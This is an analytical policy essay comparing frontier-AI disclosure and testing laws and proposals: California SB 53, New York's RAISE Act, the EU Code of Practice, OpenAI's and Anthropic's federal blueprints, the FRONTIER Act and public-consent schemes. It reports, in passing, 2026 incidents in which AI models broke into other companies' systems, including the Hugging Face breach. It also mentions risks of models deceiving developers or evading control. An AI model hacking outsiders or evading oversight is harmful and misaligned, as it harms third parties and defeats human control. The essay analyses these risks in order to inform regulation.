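Companies may not stop employees who work on severe risks from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General or certain others. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and update the employee monthly. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Engineers who have no responsibility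 for these risks do not get this protection, though California's other whistleblower laws still apply.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.01% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity or further lawsuits probably matter more than the fine.

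### How New York, Illinois and the European Union compare

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stronger bill. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's SB 53, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Much of the amended text, published by the New York State Senate under the same title, is identical to SB 53.

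The differences make New York's law somewhat tougher. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. A company that wants a slower schedule for its internal-use reports needs the regulator's agreement. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, including extra reporting requirements, and large developers pay for its work. But the amended Act contains no whistleblower protection.

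New York also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly covers the company's identity, owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing body, the office does not use it to judge whether a model is safe.

Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Legislators in California and New York had considered this requirement but removed it. The Illinois law otherwise resembles California's. Both require developers to publish a safety framework and to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), likewise groups the three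 state laws by their focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

In Europe, the AI Act imposes the legal duties, and a Code of Practice sets out detailed ways to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The European system depends less on publication than the American ones because developers give their most detailed documents to the AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission.

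| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the regulator |
| What developers publish | Safety framework and transparency report | Safety framework and transparency report | Summary of training content; summaries of the framework and model report where needed to address risk |
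| What goes only to the authority | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Full framework, model report, technical documentation and incident reports |
| Due before release? | Transparency report due by release | Transparency report due by release; disclosure statement already on file | Model report due by release, with a short extension in some cases |
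| Outside audit | Optional; the developer discloses how far outsiders took part | Optional; the developer discloses how far outsiders took part | The Code requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to a safe one or no suitable evaluator is available |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
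| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

The European fine could reach $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Code also covers a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Congress has not passed its own disclosure bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers approve it first. A 2023 bill of the same name would have had the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what developers publish about their training data and methods. That approach is closer to consumer information than to the states' focus on catastrophes.

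California and New York both allow a developer to meet its incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that are at least as strict, once the state has approved them. When Hochul signed the final RAISE Act, Davis Polk noted that no such federal rules existed. Congress could also preempt the state laws.

### The first year of SB 53

Large developers now publish frameworks that they have a legal duty to follow. The frameworks in METR's survey were public before SB 53 took effect in January, so the law does not account for all of this publishing. Since then, however, a developer that breaks its framework could face a penalty.

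That change was tested in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law in releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting outside human control, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No penalty appears to have followed.

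The case supports both sides of the argument about disclosure. Outsiders could make a specific accusation only because OpenAI had published a commitment and a system card to compare it with. But the dispute was over a sentence that OpenAI had written itself. A company that wants to avoid such accusations can keep its promise or make the next one vaguer. A regulator that can require clear commitments could limit this vagueness. New York's requirement for detail and its rule-making office may help from 2027.

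The break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2026, including the Hugging Face case that METR investigated, also exposed a problem with how California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. On a plain reading, a model can break into another company's computers without causing one. If nobody is killed or injured and the damage is far below $1 billion, only the clause on deceiving the developer is likely to apply, and a model can hack an outsider without deceiving its developer.

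The European Code fits such cases better, because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, though they do not propose abandoning its approach. A lower reporting threshold would produce more reports of near misses, the evidence legislators most need if they want to act before a catastrophe.

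It is too early to say how many incidents companies have reported. California exempts the reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of them from 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General's summaries of whistleblower reports are due from the same date. If the numbers are very low, readers will not know whether little went wrong, companies failed to report or the definitions were too narrow.

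### A compute threshold that misses leading models

Legislators had good reasons to define frontier models by computing power. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will use before training begins, but can measure the model's abilities only afterwards. A high threshold also spares small companies. But the threshold works only if dangerous models need that much computation.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in abilities to better algorithms, and said public estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high.

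SB 53 counts the initial training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 passes the threshold even though neither stage does alone. This rule probably does not bring the Claude models back within the law, however. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic staff clarified that the company's figure included reinforcement learning.

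Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had exceeded 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably had too. If any of them did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, and its revenue makes it a large one. It must then have a framework, but only for its frontier models.

For a Claude model below the threshold, SB 53 requires no transparency report and no summary of the risks of internal use. It encourages but does not require the company to report a critical safety incident. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers only statements about frontier models. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models, but for those below the threshold it would be doing so voluntarily, and SB 53 was meant to end the reliance on voluntary disclosure.

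The whistleblower section is worded more broadly, because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of a "foundation model", with no compute threshold. An employee at a frontier developer who reports a grave danger from a smaller model can therefore be protected, even though the company has no duty to publish anything about that model. A company that has never started training a model above 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer, so neither the publication duties nor this protection applies.

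New York's definition is the same, so the result will be the same when its law takes effect in January. The new office can demand more information from companies that the Act covers, but the threshold is in the statute, so changing it would probably take a vote of the legislature. Kaplan's statement makes much less difference in Europe, because a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is below the American threshold but at five times the European one. The European regulator can also designate a model below 10^25 if it poses a systemic risk.

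The choice of threshold matters, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI cited by CSIS. In May 2026 Epoch listed only three models above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates, and Kaplan's remark suggests that some may be too high. California's Department of Technology is supposed to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model falls under the law. At present, they often have to rely on what the developer tells them.

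Newsom raised part of this problem when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He warned that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He later signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to alert the legislature if developers with fewer resources might create substantial catastrophic risk, but the final version did not include this requirement.

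The law requires the California Department of Technology to review the definition of "frontier" every year, but the department can only recommend a new one. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out what it must consider in the review, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* entry gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which approves of the law's limited scope, says the law's value will depend partly on whether California keeps the definition up to date.

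Cutting the threshold to 10^25 operations would bring many more models under the law, but only for a time, because training methods improve. In Nesov's rough figures, if a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and new methods make training three times as efficient, the next developer can match it with 10^26. Another threefold gain would lower that to about 3.3 × 10^25. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would bring in more companies that are far from the frontier.

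A legal threshold based on several measures would last longer. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* suggests combining computing power with computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. A developer would still have to run the right tests, but it could not avoid the law simply by training more efficiently. California could also borrow from the law's whistleblower section and apply the reporting duties to every strong foundation model from a company that already qualifies as a large frontier developer. That would cover the missing Claude models without affecting small firms, though it would still miss a new company that reached the frontier at low cost.

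### Whether disclosure changes anything

Even with perfect coverage, a disclosure law does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. A company could accurately report that its model gives substantial help with biological weapons, explain that it considers the risk acceptable and release the model the same day. This would comply with SB 53 if the company's own framework allowed it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, criticised California for trading away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied.

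Supporters reply that the law does create liability, because a company must follow its own framework. If a company released a model in conditions where its framework promised a halt, California could now seek a penalty. This is a real but limited gain over a voluntary promise. The Attorney General can recover money after the release, but SB 53 contains no procedure for blocking it. A company can also avoid this liability by rewriting the condition before the release, or by never promising to halt.

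Disclosure also lets journalists, researchers, investors and rival companies find problems that a small state office would miss. The accusation against OpenAI came from a watchdog group, not a regulator. This scrutiny works best when reports contain enough detail to check, and the level of detail varies a good deal. It also works better against a careless company than against one willing to accept criticism in order to get to market first.

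The best evidence for disclosure as a first step is that legislators are already going beyond it. Illinois added compulsory outside evaluation to a law that otherwise resembles California's. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). On 7 December, California legislators introduced several bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research and could limit how fast models' abilities advance.

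It is harder to show that the disclosures led to these proposals. The break-ins of 2026 were alarming enough to prompt legislation even without SB 53, and the bills appeared before the state's first summary of incidents. Mowshowitz, a commentator who supports both bills, thinks AI could begin to improve itself rapidly in less than a year. On that timetable, legislators may have to vote on AB 1 and SB 27 with only one annual set of California's reports to draw on.

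## The case for compulsory testing, with or without a power to block

Under a disclosure law, a company can report a grave danger and still release the model. In June 2026 two developers proposed federal rules that would also require outside testing of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, would require an evaluation by CAISI before public release, but CAISI could not block the release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require independent evaluators to examine a developer's models regularly, and it gives legislators several options for blocking or deterring dangerous deployments.

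By 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. This one would require large developers to hire licensed private auditors.

### Amodei's comparison with aviation

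Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, makes the fullest argument for a power to block in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he released with the company's proposal. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form AI's dangers would take or how best to test for them, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws first and left more precise rules for later.

Amodei believes it is time for compulsory tests of frontier models by a qualified third party, with a government power to block or reverse the release of any model that fails. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability could, in his view, disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. He compares frontier models with cars, drugs and aircraft, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants them treated similarly to aircraft,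 whose designs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies in the United States.

The evidence is strongest for cybersecurity. Amodei predicts that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from models acting on their own may not be far behind. The case for binding rules on those dangers therefore rests more on the harm that waiting could cause than on what has already happened. That harm could be very great in biology, where, as he points out, attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Nobody can counter a spreading pathogen overnight, the way a company can send out a software fix.

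The comparison with aircraft is weaker on testing. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and compare the result with the forces it will meet in flight, whereas the link between a model's test scores and the harm it could do is much less certain. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework, Amodei writes that when the company gives itself a rigid list of requirements, those that matter little can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. Such a list would be harder to fix in law, because Congress amends laws much more slowly than a company can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic's proposal broadly avoids the problem by requiring tests without specifying what they must be.

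### Why OpenAI would evaluate without approving

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards, judge the risk of the system as a whole and recommend changes. It would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision, then publish the findings and its response to them.

OpenAI gives several reasons for this division. CAISI is young and should get new duties only when it has the staff, money and equipment for them. A strong system also needs more than one gatekeeper, so developers should be free to give other testers access before or during CAISI's review. And a slow approval process would disrupt the company's practice of releasing models in frequent steps. Elected representatives would use CAISI's findings to decide whether the country needed stricter rules.

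Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, adds that federal experts are better placed than the states to run highly technical reviews because they can access classified systems (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026). He wants CAISI to help move safety policy towards preventing harm, instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards.

Separating the two jobs has a precedent in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot order airlines to make them. Companies may speak more openly to an investigator who cannot punish them. However, the Federal Aviation Administration can act on the board's recommendations, and OpenAI's blueprint includes no equivalent regulator. An evaluation would therefore prevent harm only if the developer, which wants to sell the model, chose to act on it.

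A published warning would still have some effect. Customers might stay away, and injured people could use the warning in court, and OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability. The threat of a lawsuit works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue could not easily cover $1 billion in damage, the threshold at which most of these laws call a risk catastrophic, so the threat deters it less than it should.

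### The three texts compared

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The "most capable" models; no figures | More than 10^25 operations, plus either AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | More than 10^26 operations; audits only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Risks | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; AI self-improvement | Biological weapons; cyber; loss of control; automated research that worsens these risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; evading control |
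| Who tests | CAISI before release; private auditors every year; certified assessors periodically | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The developer, then a private auditor licensed by CAISI |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, transparency reports, CAISI's findings and the developer's response | Safety framework, system cards, risk reports every six months and the evaluator's review | Safety framework and transparency reports, but not the audits |
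| If time runs out | The developer may release without penalty | No deadline; too little time for the evaluator can count as a violation | No compulsory outside test before release, so no deadline |
| If a test goes badly | CAISI recommends changes and the developer decides | Optional powers to fine, ban further releases or restrict existing models | The auditor recommends corrections |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Rise with repeated violations and worldwide revenue, with no amounts | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and court orders |
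| State law | Preempt laws on the same frontier risks | Preempt only after Congress passes a rigorous law, and then narrowly | Preempt laws aimed at model development for three years |

Anthropic is more willing than OpenAI to let government block a model, but OpenAI is clearer that testing should come before release. Under OpenAI's proposal, every model in its top category would undergo a federal evaluation before public release. Amodei's essay implies a similar order, as for aircraft, but Anthropic's more detailed framework does not expressly require it. The framework's outside evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which comes out at least every six months, so a model could launch in March and be reviewed in June.

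OpenAI's time limit has a different weakness. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release without penalty. The limit protects companies from endless delay, but it also lets a government weaken the system by underfunding CAISI. A developer might also gain by answering CAISI's questions slowly. Congress could prevent that by starting the time limit only when CAISI has full access to the model. Anthropic deals with the problem more directly by treating too little time or access as grounds for action.

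Under the enforcement option that Anthropic describes, a government agency could act in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work well.
4. The developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with safeguards.

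The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further covered models until it fixed the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, such as making it go to court first. The company presents all of these measures as options, and says legislators could start with something lighter and come back to the question as models improve.

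Under the House draft, auditors would instead judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the benefits to outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. A model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of $1 billion. It could pass with expected benefits of $2 billion, though few people would accept a 1% chance of such a disaster. Anthropic's standard of "significant risk" is vague, but a developer could not meet it by pointing to high expected benefits.

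The three texts would also treat incidents like the Hugging Face breach differently. Anthropic copies the main features of California's definition, so a break-in that injured nobody might not need reporting. OpenAI would require reports of incidents involving "deployed models", and the model that breached Hugging Face was unreleased. The draft is broader here because it counts any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody is killed or injured.

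### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The draft ran to 269 pages and had four more supporters from both parties, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its topics ranged from school courses to data-centre cooling. House Democrats' commission on AI criticised it as too weak for the scale of the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Lehane called it "a productive step forward" and thought many of its provisions deserved support.

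On 23 July the same six members introduced the draft's frontier provisions, with several important changes, as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

It divides the larger developers into two groups. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. It must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. It must also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Redacted versions of both kinds of report must be made public, which the June draft did not require.

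The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Within seven weeks, the sponsors had added this power to the compulsory audits in their June draft. That draft let attorneys general ask a court to enforce its duties, but it gave no official a general power to suspend a model for being dangerous. Unlike an approval system, the new power leaves a developer free to release a model unless the Secretary acts.

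The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, which Kaplan says excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026. A Commerce Department official could raise the threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

In September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it by then.

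Obernolte's separate bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law got further. The House Science Committee approved it in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### An invented example

A hypothetical company, Larch, earns $600 million a year from AI and has trained a model using 3 × 10^25 operations. An outside evaluator finds that, even with its safeguards on, the model poses a significant risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. Larch wants to release the model next week.

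**OpenAI's blueprint.** The blueprint leaves the thresholds to legislators, so it is unclear whether Larch would need a CAISI evaluation. If the law covered the model, CAISI would have to evaluate it before release. If CAISI agreed with the outside evaluator and recommended stronger filters, Larch could reject the advice, publish the findings with its reasons and release the model on schedule.

Larch would still have a general duty to use "appropriate safeguards" and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. A regulator might penalise it later for failing to do so, but the blueprint does not specify which body would decide what was appropriate or how large the penalty would be. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using models that have not gone through a recognised evaluation. Larch's model would have gone through one, so the ban as written would not apply, even though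 the result was bad.

Larch falls under Anthropic's framework because it passes both the compute and revenue thresholds. It would have to publish a safety framework, a system card and regular risk reports, and give an independent evaluator access to its models and unredacted documents. The evaluator could publish any disagreement with Larch's view of the risk.

If legislators had adopted the agency powers, the evaluator's finding could count as a violation once the model was in use. The agency could seek a fine and a ban on Larch's next models until Larch fixed the problem. To restrict the model already on the market, the agency would have to show that the case was extreme. The framework is unclear about the week before release, because the violation concerns models "as deployed" and the ban concerns "further" models. Amodei plainly wants the government to be able to stop Larch before release,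 so a bill based on the framework would need to add that power explicitly.

Neither of the House bills (the June draft and the FRONTIER Act) would require anything of Larch for this model, because its training used 30% of the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's law would not cover the model either, but the European Union's would.

Suppose Larch trains a larger model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the evaluator finds the same danger. Under the June draft, Larch would be a large frontier developer, so it would have to publish its risk assessments by release and hire a licensed auditor, who could recommend corrections. Larch would then report what it had done or planned to do, and the auditor would give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. The draft does not list ignoring the auditor's advice as a violation, though later regulations might. Larch would face fines for hiding records,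 refusing access or breaking its own safety framework. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million, about 61% of its revenue.

The FRONTIER Act would give a different result. If Larch had $1.8 billion in revenue over three years and had spent more than $1 billion on AI, it would count as large but not very large. It would need an annual check that it had kept its promises, but no licensed organisation would have to judge whether those promises were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend the model if the danger was imminent, but would have no regular outside assessment to help decide when to do so.

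### Who would do the testing

All these proposals depend on independent evaluators, and few exist yet. Anthropic admits that there is no mature group of them, but its proposal would require developers to hire an evaluator within six months of the law taking effect. The June draft allows a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the year starts only when the government has licensed an organisation that can take on a client. This avoids requiring companies to buy a service that isn't available, but the duty never begins if no organisation gets a licence.

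Few companies train models on this scale, so evaluators would have few clients, and a handful of skilled teams might be enough to do the testing. But an evaluator with so few possible clients has a reason to be lenient, because it would not want to lose one.

That encourages evaluator shopping, in which companies look for whoever will ask the least of them. If one evaluator in five is lenient, a developer with a free choice can hire that one every time, but has only a 20% chance of getting it if an agency assigns evaluators at random. Anthropic suggests random assignment from a pool of highly rated evaluators, especially when the stakes are high, and paying them from a common industry fund. How evaluators are chosen matters a great deal in its scheme because one of its proposed limits would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so a lenient evaluator could leave the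 agency without grounds to act.

The House bills let developers choose their own auditors, and rely on licensing to keep standards up. Officials would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The FRONTIER Act sensibly makes an exception if the auditor had warned the developer and the developer ignored its advice. The act also protects licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Without that protection, few might enter the business, since no small firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But the protection also removes one reason to be careful, so the threat of losing a licence has to be the main deterrent to careless auditing.

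Critics can reasonably ask what these evaluators would measure when some of the dangers have no settled test. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop methods first, especially for AI that helps build its successors. Under the House bills, each organisation that wants a licence proposes its own methods and a plan for keeping them up to date. However, officials may grant a licence only if they find every part of the plan adequate to ensure an acceptable level of risk. If they read that requirement strictly and no method is good enough, they cannot license any evaluators.

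All of these schemes risk regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In aviation, for example, the FAA let Boeing's employees carry out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. AI regulators would face the same shortage of expertise outside the industry. OpenAI proposes temporary government posts for experienced AI researchers, many of whom would presumably come from developers and later return to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also proposed rules that would apply to themselves.

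Anthropic's suggested remedies include disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs with developers. Publishing evaluations may help more, because outsiders can criticise a weak one only if they can read it. On this point the FRONTIER Act clearly improves on the June draft. It would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on the number and independence of licensed organisations. Those reports could come too late to influence the first contracts, because six companies have already agreed under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with no licensing system in place.

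### What would happen to state law

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws first, then Congress adopts the common parts and preempts state rules on the same risks. Lehane argues that differing state laws would confuse people and take engineers away from safety work, particularly at small companies. That argument has limited force so far, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar and mostly apply to large developers. It would be stronger if states began to require different tests of the same model.

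Anthropic would have Congress override state law only after passing a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, federal law would replace state law only for specific functions, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and people could still sue under state law. The House draft would fail this condition because its compute threshold is ten times Anthropic's, it keeps the audits secret and it gives no agency the power to stop a dangerous model.

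The draft would preempt state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The two kinds of law are hard to separate. California requires companies to publish a report when they deploy a model, but the safety framework it requires also concerns how they build one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws. California's proposed SB 27, which would limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research, seems even more likely to be preempted.

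Timing may matter as much as scope. Suppose Congress had passed the draft on 1 March 2027 and preemption had begun that day. Developers would have had until 1 March 2028 to publish their federal safety frameworks and hire auditors. The federal transparency duties and the preemption would both have expired on 1 March 2030. States would have lost their powers for three years in return for about two years of full federal duties, and in the first year companies might not have had to follow either state or federal rules on safety frameworks.

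OpenAI's blueprint may have the same problem. It would preempt state law once the federal framework was "in place", but would delay compulsory evaluations until CAISI was ready. If Congress treated the framework as in place on the day it passed the law, states could lose their powers years before CAISI tested its first model under the new system. Anthropic's condition also depends on what Congress enacts, not on whether the new system works. Congress could close the gap by leaving each state duty in force until its federal replacement is operating, for example until licensed evaluators have finished their first reports.

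The FRONTIER Act is more specific about which state laws it would displace. According to BillTrack50's summary, the preemption clause covers new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but leaves states free to protect consumers and children. Those three duties are the core of the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. If the bill became law, the states would give up working rules for a system whose strictest checks could not start until the federal government had licensed its first evaluator.

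## The case for public debate before release, and the case for learning from gradual release

Whether review is voluntary or compulsory, experts and officials judge the model, and most people hear about it when it comes out. Some writers want the public to debate a powerful model before a company releases it, or even before the company builds it. OpenAI prefers to let people respond to models by using them. It releases models in small steps, watches what happens and adjusts. Which approach is better depends largely on whether people can form a useful opinion of a model they have never used, and whether they can still reject it once millions of others rely on it.

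### Consent to a shared risk

A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, even if the operation will probably go well, because the patient bears the risk. Supporters of early debate apply the same principle to AI. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, its developer puts everyone at risk, including people who have never used a chatbot.

The best-known appeal to this principle is the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, launched it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until it has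 "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute lists about 134,000 signatures.

Scientists would judge whether superintelligence is safe, but even a system they considered safe would stay prohibited if most people opposed it. Stuart Russell, another AI scientist who signed, denies that this is a ban in the usual sense and calls it "a proposal to require adequate safety measures". That describes the need for scientists' approval better than the need for public support, because people might oppose superintelligence for reasons other than safety, such as losing their jobs.

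The signatories want the public to decide whether companies may build superintelligence, well before any decision about release. The Hugging Face breach supports this timing, because the OpenAI model responsible was unreleased and asking for consent at release would have been too late.

But the Statement does not specify how to measure public support, or in which countries. A 60% vote in the United States would not commit people in India, who would share the risk. Medical consent also works differently, because one patient can refuse an operation while another goes ahead, whereas nobody can individually refuse superintelligence. Any real procedure would therefore let a majority accept a risk on behalf of a minority that had rejected it, as democracies already do with nuclear power. That would still give people more say than a decision by a few companies, but it would not be consent in the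 medical sense.

If advanced AI would speed up the search for a cancer drug, delaying it would also harm patients who die in the meantime and never agreed to wait. A vote could weigh their interests against the risk, whereas a strict rule against imposing risk without consent would ignore them.

### Choices that experts cannot make for everyone

Suppose testers estimate that a model has a 1% chance of helping someone carry out a deadly attack, and that it would also make several new medicines available a year earlier. Better tests could improve both estimates, but no test can show whether the medicines are worth the risk. People who agree on the facts could still disagree about that because they value safety, health and freedom differently.

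Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, makes this argument in a speech summarised in DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*. In her view, experts can say what is possible, but deciding what is desirable takes public deliberation. Her examples are mostly uses of AI, such as facial recognition in schools and predictive policing. She gives AI companies some credit for experimenting with public input, but points out that they still set the agenda and treat the results as advice. She asks whether a process can ever be real oversight if the organisation it is meant to govern commissions it.

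The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, wants to ask people around the world what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. The answers would go into a global constitution for AI. Landemore proposes three stages, in case time runs out:

1. Language models from the big AI companies question very large numbers of people online and produce a draft within months.
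2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as moderators.
3. Citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums feed into a global assembly that can approve, change or replace the text.

Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because AI users do not represent humanity and the models have values of their own. It would also depend on the companies whose power it is meant to check.

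In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Kevin Frazier (2026) makes a narrower proposal, in which 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three model constitutions, documents that set out the values and rules developers train their models to follow. After a three-month briefing, they would choose from texts submitted by developers, researchers and members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures. The federal government would then buy only models trained on one of the three. Companies could refuse but would lose federal contracts.

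In *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, Ned Cooper (2023) proposes that users and developers deliberate with people who are affected by a model but do not use it, such as teachers whose pupils use ChatGPT. They would discuss how the model works and where companies should deploy it.

| Proposal | What the public would decide | What force the decision would have |
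|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Whether companies may build superintelligence | The prohibition would stay until both conditions were met |
| Landemore | What AI is for, what it must never do and who governs it | Moral and political pressure, like that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights |
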